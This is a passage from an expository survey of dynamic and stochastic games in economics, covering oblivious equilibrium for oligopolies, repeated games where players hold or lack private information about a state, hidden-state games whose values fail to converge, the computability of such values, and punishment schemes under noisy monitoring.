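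Benkard, Jeziorski and Van Roy (2008), in *Nonstationary Oblivious Equilibrium*, assume that every firm knows the initial industry state but never updates this information. Firms predict the industry's path from the initial state, as they do in a nonatomic game whose initial distribution they know. The predictions become less reliable if a few large firms have unexpected luck or a common shock hits the industry. Benkard, Jeziorski and Weintraub (2024), in *Transitional Market Dynamics in Complex Environments*, address this by having firms recompute the equilibrium as new industry states occur. They apply both versions to a case of technology adoption and two classic industry models, and find behavior close to Markov perfect equilibrium in the short and long run in a wide variety of settings. Firms that recompute must still observe the industry, so this version only reduces their calculations.

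### Watching only the largest firms

When a few firms dominate a market, a natural approach is for each firm to track them and ignore the rest. Benkard, Jeziorski and Weintraub (2015), in *Oblivious Equilibrium for Concentrated Industries*, call the resulting equilibrium partially oblivious. Each firm knows its own state and the states of the dominant firms, and expects the smaller firms to be at their average state given what the dominant firms are doing. With two dominant firms, the problem is about as hard to solve as a game with three firms, regardless of the number of small firms.

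The past is informative again in this model because small firms responded to the dominant firms' earlier states, so those states help predict the small firms' current states. In principle, a firm should use the whole history. Benkard and colleagues allow only short histories, and report that longer ones made little difference in the models they tried. They also assume that small firms never become dominant and dominant firms never become small, which is reasonable for a decade or two in many industries. They note that the top two firms changed places in only 18 of 45 industries over 23 years.

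The tests used markets with eight firms and eight possible states. In a logit model where the largest firm had between 10% and 30% of the market, consumer surplus and profits were typically within 1–2% of their levels in the Markov perfect equilibrium, even when firms were fully oblivious. A small firm could gain at most 1.5% by watching all its competitors.

Benkard and colleagues designed a second model as a worst case for oblivious equilibrium. Firms sold identical products and invested to reduce their costs, and the largest firm's market share ranged from 30% to nearly 100%. Oblivious equilibrium got consumer surplus and profits wrong by almost 40% in the worst cases. Tracking three dominant firms reduced these errors to 5% or less, unless firms lost their advantages so quickly that more than a third of the smallest firms became leaders within 100 periods. Plain oblivious equilibrium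 failed mainly when the two largest firms had over 90% of the market, which is true of only about 1% of US manufacturing industries.

Being watched also changes how a firm behaves. The dominant and small firms in these experiments had the same costs and opportunities, but the dominant firms invested more in every state because competitors could see their investment and were discouraged from investing or entering. Competitors would not have noticed the same investment by a small firm. The watched firms therefore became larger and stayed larger. Restricting what firms can see merely to make a model easier to solve can thus create behavior that was not in the original game.

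A few summary statistics could replace some of the missing information about small firms. *A Framework for Dynamic Oligopoly in Concentrated Industries* (Ifrach and Weintraub, 2017) lets each firm observe the dominant firms' states and a few moments of the distribution of small firms, such as their average size. Unlike the model with fixed dominant firms, it also lets small firms become dominant and dominant firms become small.

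A strategy based only on the current average need not be optimal, because two markets with the same average can develop differently. If small firms in the pricing game hold five units each on average, they may all have five, or half may have ten and half none. In the second case, half of them cannot sell anything next week. A firm that knows only the current average cannot tell these cases apart, but past averages might help it do so. Weintraub and colleagues considered summary statistics before settling on oblivious equilibrium, but could not prove that behavior based on them would be close to a Markov perfect equilibrium.

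### Empirical uses

Economists can now estimate much more complex games than they can usually solve, as Aguirregabiria and colleagues note. But to predict the effect of a new tax or regulation, they still need to compute an equilibrium under the new rules. Oblivious equilibrium makes this possible for larger industries. Weintraub and colleagues cite Xu's study of research spending by Korean electric motor makers and Qi's study of cigarette advertising rules, neither of which would have been feasible with exact computation. Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub extend the approach to other stochastic games with many players, including competition between supply chains.

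The most detailed comparison in an empirical model is for the ready-mix concrete industry. Benkard and colleagues used a model that Allan Collard-Wexler had estimated from US data, with up to ten firms in a local market and three possible sizes for each. The oblivious equilibrium had about 6% fewer firms than the Markov perfect equilibrium, and the other statistics they compared were also within 6%. Tracking one or two dominant firms helped only a little, and the results didn't nearly match the Markov perfect equilibrium until firms tracked four. The oblivious equilibrium took a few seconds to compute, the version with four dominant firms took a few hours, and the Markov perfect equilibrium took months.

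Exact computation also requires simplifications. The model of the concrete industry allows only three firm sizes because more would have made it too hard to solve. With oblivious and partially oblivious strategies, Benkard and colleagues could use much finer size categories, in models with up to 66 billion industry states. Small and medium-sized firms were equally common with three sizes, but with finer categories there were nearly twice as many medium-sized firms as small ones. For this industry, restricting firms to three sizes distorted the results more than assuming that they ignore their competitors.

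## Private states that actions reveal

When players can see each other's actions but not each other's states, a player who acts on private information may reveal it. The transmitters discussed earlier did not face this risk because no one observed their actions.

### One informed player

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler analyzed the simplest case in the 1960s. Chance picks a state at the start, which never changes, and only player 1 learns what it is. The players then repeat a zero-sum game that depends on the state. They see each other's actions, but player 2 does not see the payoffs, which could give the state away. One of their examples has two equally likely states, A and B, with these payoffs to player 1:

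| | State A, Left | State A, Right | State B, Left | State B, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Player 1's good action is Top in state A and Bottom in state B. In a single round, player 1 should play the good action. Player 2 has to guess between Left and Right, so player 1 earns 1/2 on average. In a repeated game, playing the good action reveals the state. If player 2 sees Top in the first round, player 2 knows that the state is A and plays Right from then on. Player 1 earns nothing after the first round, so the average payoff in a long game is close to 0.

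Player 1 does better by ignoring the state and choosing Top or Bottom with equal probability in every round, so that player 2 learns nothing about the state. Whichever column player 2 chooses, it lets player 1 earn a payoff in half of the cases, and player 1 has picked the matching row in half of those, so player 1 earns 1/4 per round on average.

More generally, let p be the probability that player 2 assigns to state A. If player 1 ignores the state, the players are in effect playing an average game with payoffs p at (Top, Left), 1 − p at (Bottom, Right), and 0 otherwise. Player 1 can guarantee u(p) = p(1 − p) by playing Top with probability 1 − p. The function u is called the non-revealing value.

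### How much to reveal

Concealing everything is not always best for player 1. In another standard example, the two states are again equally likely, and player 2 can either guess the state or pass. Player 1 gets 0 if the guess is correct and 4 if it is wrong. If player 2 passes, player 1 gets 2 for an action that matches the state and −2 for one that doesn't.

If player 1 ignores the state, player 2 can always pass, and player 1 averages 0. If player 1 reveals the state, player 2 always guesses correctly, and player 1 again gets 0. Player 1 can instead choose the action that matches the state with probability 3/4 at the start and repeat the chosen action forever. Player 2 then believes with probability 3/4 that the action matches the state, and learns nothing more from the repetition. Player 1 averages 4 × 1/4 = 1 if player 2 guesses the more likely state, and 2 × 3/4 − 2 × 1/4 = 1 if player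 2 passes. Player 1 therefore earns at least 1 per round by revealing only part of the information.

Aumann and Maschler showed how to find the best amount to reveal. By choosing actions with different probabilities in different states, player 1 can move player 2's belief from p to any set of beliefs pₘ with probabilities λₘ, as long as their average is still p. If player 1 then ignores the state, the payoff is u(pₘ). The most that player 1 can earn in this way is

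cav u(p) = max Σ λₘ u(pₘ), subject to Σ λₘ pₘ = p and Σ λₘ = 1.

As a function of p, this is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. They proved that it is also the value of the infinitely repeated game. In the guessing game, u is 0 at p = 1/2 but reaches its maximum of 1 at p = 1/4 and p = 3/4, so the value is 1. In the first example, u(p) = p(1 − p) is already concave, so spreading out player 2's beliefs could only lower the average of u, and the value is 1/4.

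The first example also shows why player 1 cannot do better in the long run. In any round, player 1's expected payoff is at most p(1 − p) plus half the average distance by which the action moves player 2's belief. To keep earning more than 1/4, player 1 therefore has to keep moving that belief. But a belief updated by Bayes' rule is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after an update equals its value before. Since it must stay between 0 and 1, it cannot keep moving far. If it starts at 1/2, the expected squares of its moves add up to at most 1/4. Over n rounds, the average move is then at most 1/(2√n), and player 1's average payoff is at most 1/4 + 1/(4√n). This bound is 0.5 for one round, 0.275 for 100 and 0.2525 for 10,000.

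The calculation assumes that player 2 knows player 1's strategy, but player 2 does not need to. A zero-sum game of 10,000 rounds has a value, so player 2 has a strategy that limits player 1's average payoff to 0.2525 whatever player 1 does. Renault, in *The value of Markov chain games with lack of information*, describes how to extend this to an endless game by having player 2 play the strategy for 10,000 rounds, forget everything and start again.

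The theorem applies to average payoffs. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) extends the formula to other ways of evaluating an infinite game, but only for what player 1 can guarantee. Player 2 may be unable to hold player 1 to that amount. Beliefs also converge in games that are not zero-sum. *Repeated games with incomplete information* (2014) notes that players are therefore likely to stop revealing much after finitely many periods, although some equilibria of games without discounting cannot be approximated in this way.

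### When the state changes

A permanent state is an extreme case, since a firm's inventory or costs change from year to year. Renault let the state follow a Markov chain, with player 1 seeing each new state before acting. In the two-state example, let q be the probability that the state stays the same from one period to the next. If q = 1/2, each period's state is independent of the last, so today's action reveals nothing about tomorrow's state. Player 1 can then play the good action every time and earn 1/2.

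For larger q, player 1 has to balance the current payoff against what the action reveals. *On a Markov Game with Incomplete Information* (Hörner, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2005) proves that the value is q/(4q − 1) for q between 1/2 and 2/3. Player 1 can achieve this value with a short-sighted rule that maximizes the current payoff while keeping player 2 indifferent between Left and Right.

Suppose q = 2/3 and player 1 has just revealed that the state was A. Player 2 now believes that it is A with probability 2/3. If the state has changed to B, player 1 plays Bottom. If it is still A, player 1 plays Top half the time and bluffs with Bottom otherwise. This earns player 1 an average of 1/3 whichever column player 2 chooses. After seeing Bottom, player 2 considers the two states equally likely, so in the next period player 1 plays the good action, earns 1/2 on average and reveals the state again.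 Player 1 spends 60% of periods in the first situation and 40% in the second, for an average of 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.4.

Player 2's best strategy is simpler and depends only on player 1's last action. With q = 2/3, player 2 plays Right with probability 0.8 after Top, and Left with probability 0.8 after Bottom.

The value falls as the state becomes more persistent:

| Probability that the state stays the same | Value to player 1 |
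|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.429 |
| 0.667 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.380 |
| 0.759 | 0.348 |
| 0.9 | Between 0.25 and 0.285 |
| 0.99 | Between 0.25 and 0.253 |
| 1 | 0.25 |

The ranges for 0.9 and 0.99 come from the same argument about beliefs. Between periods, player 2's belief moves back toward 1/2 because the state may have changed, and its distance from 1/2 is multiplied by 2q − 1. Player 1 can then move the belief again, so the value is at most 1/4 + (1/(2q − 1)² − 1)/16. Player 1 can always get 1/4 by ignoring the state. These bounds are close when q is near 1, so player 1 gains very little from knowing a state that rarely changes.

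Even this small game is hard to solve exactly. In *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information*, Bressaud and Quas (2014) used dynamical systems theory to prove that the short-sighted rule remains optimal up to q = 0.719. They also found that the rule fails at about 0.733, although Hörner and colleagues had shown that it is optimal at about 0.759. When q is about 0.907, the rule earns only 0.246, so player 1 would do better to ignore the state.

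Renault proved that the game has a value for any Markov chain with finitely many states. The proof relies on player 1 being able to use information without revealing anything that matters in the long run. If every state can eventually follow every other, and the chain does not move in fixed cycles, player 1 can act on the state for a long time, then ignore it until player 2's belief has drifted back to the long-run frequencies and what player 2 learned no longer helps.

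Some chains combine temporary and permanent information. In one of Renault's examples, the state either moves back and forth between a and b or stays at c forever. Player 1 can use the difference between a and b repeatedly. But once player 2 learns that the state is not c, that information never goes out of date.

### Reasoning from what both players know

When only player 1 has a secret, player 1 can always calculate what player 2 should believe. When both players have secrets, each needs to know the other's strategy to interpret the other's actions. Gensbittel and Renault (2018), in *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides*, proved that if the players' private states follow independent Markov chains, the value of a zero-sum game approaches a limit as the game gets longer. A formula links the value of a game to the values of the games that could follow its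 first period, but Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton (2014), in *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information*, point out that neither player can use it directly to choose a strategy, because the new beliefs in the formula depend on the opponent's strategy.

*Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues, 2012) identifies a class of games that avoids this difficulty, including games that are not zero-sum. Its common-information method is easiest to follow in a version of the pricing game. Two firms restock by a fixed amount each week and see each other's prices. Each firm knows its own current inventory, and a public report gives both firms' inventories from the week before.

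The first step is to separate past prices and inventories, which both firms know, from each firm's current inventory, which only that firm knows. Anyone can calculate the probability of each combination of current inventories from the public facts and the distribution of demand. These probabilities make up the shared belief, π.

The second step is to treat each firm as choosing a pricing rule instead of a price. In this version of the game, each firm's manager knows only the public facts and sends a clerk a rule such as "charge $8 if we have more than ten units and $10 otherwise". The clerk checks the warehouse and sets the price. The managers all have the same information, so their game has no private information, and its state is π. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the managers' game corresponds to an equilibrium of the original game, and vice versa.

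Finally, we solve the managers' game backward. We start with the final week and find a pair of equilibrium rules for each possible π. We then do the same for each earlier week in turn, adding the expected value of the next week's π to each firm's profit. If players can randomize, each of these one-period games has an equilibrium, so the method always finds one for the whole game.

Nayyar and colleagues work through a two-period example. Player 1 sees a state that is either 0 or 1, player 2 sees a signal of it that is right two-thirds of the time, and both learn everything about a period once it is over. The next state depends on the current one and on whether the players chose the same action. At the start of the second period, the players' shared belief therefore assigns state 1 a probability of 3/4, 3/5 or 1/2. In that period, it is an equilibrium for both to choose action 1 whatever they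 see. Player 1's expected cost then equals the probability of state 1, and player 2's is zero. Adding these expected costs to the first-period costs gives another one-period game. In its equilibrium, each player chooses 1 after seeing 0, and 0 after seeing 1.

The method requires that the shared belief not depend on the players' strategies. If z is the new public information, it must be possible to write

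πₜ₊₁ = F(πₜ, zₜ₊₁)

without mentioning the rules that the players used. The pricing game meets this condition because the report soon reveals last week's inventories, so nobody has to infer them from prices. If the report came two weeks late, last week's price would still be evidence about last week's inventory, but only for someone who knew the firm's pricing rule. The condition also holds if no action affects the state and the players' actions do not become public. In Aumann and Maschler's game, no action affects the state, but player 2 sees player 1's actions, so the condition fails.

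Without this condition, a player can exploit the other's mistaken beliefs. If firm 2 secretly changes its pricing rule, firm 1 still interprets firm 2's prices by the old rule and forms a wrong belief. Firm 2 knows both the correct belief and firm 1's incorrect one, and its best strategy may depend on both, so a single shared belief is no longer enough to describe the situation. The one-period games also become harder, because a firm can't choose the best price for each inventory level separately. Changing the price it charges when it has ten units also changes what its price reveals when it has two.

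The problem disappears if the players have the same payoffs. They can agree on their rules in advance, and nobody gains by secretly departing from the best plan.

### Reports that others can check

In a zero-sum game, whatever a player reveals can only help the opponent. In other games, players may gain by sharing what they know, if they can trust each other's reports. For example, suppose two workshops share a machine that only one can use each week. Using it is worth 3 to a workshop with an urgent order and 1 to a workshop without one. Each has an urgent order half the time, independently of the other, and urgent periods tend to last several weeks. If the workshops simply take turns, each averages 1 per week. If the machine always goes to a workshop with an urgent order when there is one, its use is worth 3 in 75% of weeks and 1 in the rest, so each workshop averages 1.25. But each would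 like to claim that its order is urgent every week.

Escobar and Toikka show that patient players can overcome this problem in most games of this kind. In their model, players see each other's actions and can send messages, and each player's private state can eventually change from any value to any other. Except in special cases, as δ approaches 1, equilibrium payoffs can approximate any efficient payoffs that give each player more than a certain minmax level, without players paying each other to tell the truth.

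Repeated play helps because everyone knows how often each state occurs over the long run. A workshop that claims an urgent order in 80% of weeks is almost certainly lying, and the other can start to ignore its claims. If a workshop can make such claims in only about half of weeks before being ignored, it should save them for when its orders really are urgent. If the state were permanent, the record of claims would not expose a lie, because a workshop that always claimed to have urgent orders might be telling the truth.

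### Trials with private results

Players can also create private information by experimenting. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025) study two players who take turns choosing between a safe option, which pays nothing, and a risky one, which may be good or bad. Each trial of the risky option is costly. It succeeds with a fixed probability if the option is good and never succeeds if the option is bad, so a player who has one success knows the option is good and keeps using it. Both players see who tries the risky option, but only the player who tries it sees the result.

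For example, suppose two firms are considering a new technology that is good with probability 1/3. A trial costs 1, and a successful one pays 2.5. If the technology is good, a trial succeeds with probability 0.8. Each firm discounts its next turn by a factor of δ = 0.9.

If both firms see all results, one failure ends the trials. That failure lowers the probability that the technology is good from 0.333 to 0.091, and a firm that pays for its own trial needs a probability of at least 0.109. A second trial would still raise the firms' combined payoff, because a trial does so whenever the probability is above about 0.060. But the firm that paid for it would receive only part of the benefit.

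If the results are private, the second firm sees that the first has run a trial but not that it failed, so it still believes the technology is good with probability 1/3. Waiting to see whether the first firm continues would reveal the result but cost more than it saves. In equilibrium, each firm therefore runs one trial and stops if it fails. If the technology is bad, they run two trials in total, although one would maximize their combined payoff.

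Renault and colleagues prove that making results private never reduces the number of trials of a bad option in equilibrium. A player who sees the other continue has some reason to think the other has succeeded, and so is more optimistic than if all failures were public. A player whose trials have failed may also run another as a bluff, hoping that the other will run one too. The other player knows this and gives less weight to continued trials as evidence of success, and the trials of a bad option always stop eventually.

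The players may now experiment too much. Let N be the number of trials of a bad option that would be best for the players as a group. Renault and colleagues consider equilibria in which nobody randomizes and the other players assume that a player who switches to the safe option has not succeeded. In these equilibria, the number of trials is more than N − 2 and less than 2N, and can come close to 2N for some parameters. Such equilibria do not always exist, because the temptation to bluff can force players to randomize. In a similar model by Heidhues, Rady and Strack, the players can also talk to each other at any time, and can reach the best number of trials if they are optimistic enough at the start.

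## A shared state that no player sees

If nobody can see the state and everyone has the same evidence about it, players do not have to work out what the others know. In a hidden stochastic game, the players see one another's actions and a public signal in each period, but not the state. In a state-blind game, they see only the actions.

### The common belief as a state

A typical case is a group of firms that set prices without knowing whether demand is in a boom or a slump. Suppose that demand stays the same from one period to the next with probability 0.9, and that a public signal in each period identifies the current level correctly 80% of the time. The firms start with even odds. After a good signal, the probability of a boom is

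0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Demand may change before the next period, so the firms start that period with a belief of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

In general, if the players hold belief b, take actions a and see signal s, their next belief is

b′(z′) = Σ b(z) p(z′, s | z, a) / Σ b(z) p(s | z, a),

where both sums run over the possible current states z. As in the earlier fishing example, the players' strategies do not appear in this formula. Player i's expected payoff, Σ b(z) rᵢ(z, a), also depends only on the belief and the actions. The players can therefore treat the belief as a state that they all see, and a Markov strategy gives an action for each belief.

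Such a strategy can also include experiments. Yamamoto (2019) points out in *Stochastic games with hidden states* that firms may choose their prices partly to learn about demand. A price that makes the signal more informative spreads out the possible beliefs for the next period, and a firm can weigh the value of that information against today's profit.

All of this depends on the players having the same information. If one fishing fleet secretly takes more than its share, a single shared belief is no longer enough. The same is true of the games that the method of Nayyar and colleagues excludes. Even a firm's own profits could give it private evidence about demand. Yamamoto avoids this by making each payoff depend only on the actions and the public signal.

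### Too many beliefs

As noted earlier, this new state can take infinitely many values. In the demand example, two signals already lead to four different beliefs:

| Signals so far | Probability of a boom next period |
|---|---|
| Good, good | 0.835 |
| Bad, good | 0.567 |
| Good, bad | 0.433 |
| Bad, bad | 0.165 |

The order of the signals matters because demand may have changed since the earlier signal, so the firms cannot simply count the good signals. After 20 periods, there are more than a million possible sequences.

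*Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, by Jérôme Renault and Bruno Ziliotto, notes that for a fixed discount factor below 1, there is always an equilibrium in which players' actions depend only on the current belief about the state.

The difficulty arises when players become very patient. Bewley and Kohlberg proved in 1976 that the value of a zero-sum game with finitely many visible states and actions approaches a limit as δ approaches 1. Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that such games also have a uniform value, an amount that each player can guarantee, to within any small margin, in every sufficiently long game without knowing its length. Their proof requires finitely many states, so it does not apply to a game whose states are beliefs.

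### A value that never settles

Ziliotto (2013) showed in *Zero-sum repeated games* that the limit can fail to exist even when both players see all the actions and signals. The later paper with Renault uses a simpler version of the same mechanism, which starts with a one-player problem.

Player 1 currently earns nothing and can either wait or jump. Jumping wins a prize if the hidden state is safe, but leaves player 1 with nothing forever if it is dangerous. At first, player 1 knows that the state is dangerous. After each period of waiting, a public signal is favorable with probability α, in which case the probability of danger is multiplied by α. Otherwise, player 1 learns that the state is dangerous and has to start again.

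Suppose α = 0.01. Player 1 can then reduce the risk to 0.01, 0.0001, 0.000001 and so on, but not to any level in between. Reaching a risk of 0.01 takes 100 periods on average, and reaching 0.0001 takes 10,100. If player 1 jumps when the risk is r, the share of the prize lost to failure and delay is about

r + (1 − δ)/((1 − α)r).

The ideal risk is close to √(1 − δ). The loss approaches zero as player 1 becomes more patient, but it is several times larger when the ideal risk falls between two available levels.

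Now add a second player with the same problem but different risk levels. In every period, one player earns 1 and the other earns 0. The player earning 0 can wait or jump. If a jump succeeds, the players swap positions, and if it fails, the other player earns 1 forever. If L₁ and L₂ are the players' losses from the formula above, player 1's share of the total payoff is about L₂/(L₁ + L₂). Both losses approach zero, but their ratio need not settle down. With α = 0.01 for player 1 and 0.001 for player 2, the results are:

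| 1 − δ | Ideal risk | Player 1's loss | Player 2's loss | Player 1's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 0.17 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 0.83 |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.17 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.83 |

When the ideal risk is 10⁻³, player 2 can choose exactly that level, while player 1 must choose between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴. When the ideal risk is 10⁻⁴, player 1 has the advantage. The pattern repeats every time 1 − δ shrinks by a factor of 10¹², so player 1's share never approaches a limit.

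In Ziliotto's original game, the value oscillates between 1/2 and 5/9. This disproved two conjectures by Jean-François Mertens. One was that every zero-sum repeated game has a limit value. The other was that a player who sees everything the opponent sees can guarantee that limit in a long game.

Renault and Ziliotto extend the result to a game with common interests. In the first period, each player chooses A or B. If both choose A, each gets 0.3 per period forever, and if both choose B, each gets 0.7. If they choose differently, they play the waiting game, and the player who chose B takes the role of player 1. When that role is worth 0.17, A is better whatever the other player does, because it gives 0.3 rather than 0.17 against A and 0.83 rather than 0.7 against B. When the role is worth 0.83, B is better in both cases. So with the numbers in the table, each player gets 0.3 when 1 − δ is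 10⁻⁶ and 0.7 when it is 10⁻⁸.

The full example has 13 states, and each player can slightly raise or lower the other's payoff in every period. For some discount factors arbitrarily close to 1, each player's equilibrium payoff can be anything from 0.25 to 0.35, and for others, anything from 0.65 to 0.75. Neither small changes to the payoffs nor communication between the players removes the gap. The players always know what they are currently earning and are uncertain only about what a jump would do.

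The set of equilibrium payoffs can also fail to converge when players see the state. But Renault and Ziliotto prove that in two-player games with a visible state and finitely many states and actions, one can always pick an equilibrium for each discount factor so that the payoffs approach a limit. This is impossible in their game with a hidden state.

These examples show that "very patient" can be too vague a description to determine the outcome, although we can still predict play for a particular discount factor. The swings in the table also occur at extreme levels of patience. If a period is one day, 1 − δ = 10⁻⁶ corresponds to an annual interest rate of about 0.04%.

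### When the starting point stops mattering

The waiting game depends on mistakes that the players can never undo. Yamamoto proves a folk theorem for games in which the starting point does not matter in the long run. The theorem requires that, as δ approaches 1, the set of feasible payoffs and each player's minmax payoff approach limits that do not depend on the initial belief. The players must also see a public random draw, and the set of feasible payoffs above the minmax levels must have as many dimensions as there are players. Sufficiently patient players can then sustain any payoffs in the interior of this set, whatever their initial belief.

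The condition on the starting point matters because a deviation today changes tomorrow's belief. If that change affected which payoffs were possible later, the other players might no longer be able to punish the deviator.

Punishments also need a new design. When there are finitely many visible states, the players can hold a deviator to the minmax payoff for a fixed number of periods and then reward those who carried out the punishment. With infinitely many beliefs, a deviator may earn well above the minmax payoff over any fixed number of periods. Yamamoto's players instead use the random draw after each period to continue the punishment with probability p. The punishment is then equivalent to an infinite game with discount factor pδ, so the players can use the minmax strategies for that game. If p = 0.99, a punishment lasts 100 periods on average, which has little effect on the overall payoffs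 of very patient players.

The condition on the starting point holds if every signal and every next state are possible whatever the current state and actions. The demand example meets it. Suppose one analyst starts with a belief of 0.9 and another with 0.1, and both see the same signals. The gap between their beliefs falls from 0.8 to 0.07 after three good signals, and to 0.30 after a good signal, a bad one and another good one.

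A fishery does not meet the requirement, because the stock cannot be at its highest level just after a very large catch. Yamamoto therefore gives weaker conditions, which concern the set of states that the players consider possible. For feasible payoffs, the players, acting together, must be able to move from any such set to any other, except sets that they are bound to leave eventually. The minmax payoffs require a similar condition. Yamamoto's fishery satisfies both conditions, but a fishery that could collapse permanently would not if restraint could prevent the collapse. The prospects of patient fleets would then depend heavily on whether the stock had already collapsed.

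### When the order of actions doesn't matter

Some state-blind games have a uniform value even if the players' actions have permanent effects. In *Commutative Stochastic Games*, Venel (2018) studies games in which the order of the players' actions does not affect the probabilities of the resulting states.

Extraction from an oil field is a simple example. If two firms together take 2 units and then 3, they leave the same amount as if they take 3 and then 2. The order does matter for a fish stock that grows by 10% after each catch. If the stock starts at 10 units, taking 2 and then 3 leaves 6.38, while taking 3 and then 2 leaves 6.27.

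If the order of actions does not matter, the players can work out their belief from how many times they have played each combination of actions. Venel proves that every zero-sum state-blind game of this kind with finitely many states and actions has a uniform value. A similar proof shows that two-player games with other payoffs have an equilibrium that works in all sufficiently long games. The order matters in the waiting game because waiting for a favorable signal before jumping is much safer than jumping first.

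### Shorter periods

Shorter periods can also make players more patient from one period to the next. Novikov (2024), in *Zero-Sum State-Blind Stochastic Games with Vanishing Stage Duration*, studies players who act at times 0, h, 2h and so on. Both the payoff in each period and the probability of leaving a state are proportional to h. If demand changes with probability 0.1 in a period of length 1, it changes with probability 0.01 in a period of length 0.1.

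As h approaches 0, the value always approaches a limit. When there are two states, p is the belief in one of them, and a payoff at time t has a weight proportional to e^(−ρt), the limit v satisfies

ρv(p) = val[ρg(a, p) + m(a, p) v′(p)].

Here g is the expected payoff, m is the rate at which the actions a change the belief, and val is the value of the zero-sum game in which the players choose a. The players therefore weigh their current payoff against the effect of their actions on the belief. The function v can have kinks, where v′ does not exist, so Novikov uses a more general kind of solution, a viscosity solution, and shows that it is unique.

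This is consistent with the examples without a limit. As periods get shorter, the discount factor per period approaches 1, but the state also changes more slowly from one period to the next. In the waiting game, the players become more patient while the state keeps changing at the same rate per period. Novikov notes that, in games with public signals, there is no general connection between the values for very patient players with periods of length 1 and the values as periods become very short.

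### What an algorithm can solve

For a fixed discount factor below 1, payoffs in the distant future add little to the value, so an algorithm can approximate it by considering only a limited number of periods. But computer scientists do not expect a fast general method for finding a single player's best plan over a fixed number of periods. This problem is NP-complete if the player sees no signals and PSPACE-complete if the player sees some.

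Long-run averages are harder still. Madani and colleagues proved that no algorithm can approximate the best long-run average in every such problem, even for a single player who sees no signals. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2024) identifies a class of these one-player problems in which approximation is possible because the distant past's influence on the player's belief fades at a guaranteed rate, whatever the player does.

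In the demand example without signals, the gap between any two beliefs shrinks by 20% each period, so after 21 periods it is less than 0.01. If the gap shrank at the same rate in a problem where actions affected the state, the last 21 actions would determine the belief to within 0.01. An algorithm could then treat each list of 21 actions as a state, which would give about two million states with two possible actions. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take 31 periods and about two billion states, so a problem that is solvable in principle can still be impractical to solve.

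*Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to two-player zero-sum games with public signals. Its condition requires a target belief for each pair of strategies and each level of accuracy. Whatever the players' initial belief, after a fixed number of periods there must be at least a fixed chance that their belief is within that accuracy of the target. Under this condition, the game has a uniform value that does not depend on the initial belief. An algorithm can approximate this value if the number of periods and the minimum chance are computable for each level of accuracy.

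No algorithm can always compute this value exactly, in the sense of deciding whether it is above a given number. If the value is exactly 1/2, for instance, ever better approximations may never reveal whether it is slightly more. The results for long-run values in games with finitely many states and actions are as follows:

| Type of game | Uniform value exists | Algorithm can approximate it | Algorithm can compute it exactly |
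|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, visible state | Always | Yes | Yes |
| One player, hidden state | Always | Not in general | Not in general |
| Zero-sum, hidden state | Not always | Not in general | Not in general |
| Zero-sum, hidden state, 2026 condition | Always | Yes, if the constants are computable | Not in general |

The 2026 condition holds if, after some fixed number of periods, every state can follow every other, whatever actions the players took and whatever signals they saw. The demand example meets this condition, but the waiting game does not, because a player who starts out certain of a permanent win or loss stays certain of it. Chatterjee and colleagues also try a more direct extension of the 2024 condition to games with signals, but find it too weak. They adapt Ziliotto's example to construct a game that satisfies this extension but has no uniform value.

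## Seeing past actions with noise or in private

Unlike the players in a hidden stochastic game, many firms know their market well but can't see the discounts their rivals offer in private. A drop in sales could come from a rival's price cut or a slow month. Monitoring is public if all players see the same signal of past actions, and private if each sees a different one.

### Punishing on weak evidence

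Consider again the prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets −1. The players now see only a public signal, which is "bad" with probability 0.1 if both cooperate and 0.5 if one defects. (These payoffs are averages. What a player actually receives depends only on their own action and the signal, so it reveals nothing more.)

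Suppose the players cooperate until the first bad signal and then defect forever. The discounted value of cooperating, V, satisfies V = 2 + 0.9δV, so V = 2/(1 − 0.9δ). A player who defects gains 1 immediately but reduces the probability that cooperation continues from 0.9 to 0.5, which lowers the expected future payoff by 0.4δV. Defection is therefore not profitable if δ is at least 1/1.7, or about 0.59, compared with 1/3 when actions are visible. Cooperation lasts only ten periods on average, so with δ = 0.9, each player's discounted average payoff is just 1.05 per period.

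A milder punishment is better. Let L be the amount by which a bad signal lowers a player's average future payoff. To deter defection, 0.4δL must be at least 1 − δ. The smallest sufficient L costs each player 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 per period, which is the gain from defecting (1) times the probability of a false alarm, divided by the amount by which a defection raises the probability of a bad signal. This leaves an average of 1.75. The players can achieve it by using a public random draw to decide whether a bad signal starts a punishment:

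| Response to a bad signal | Average payoff at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Defect forever | 1.05 |
| Defect for two periods | 1.71 |
| Defect forever with probability 0.16, otherwise carry on | 1.75 |

Defecting for a single period would be too weak to deter anyone.

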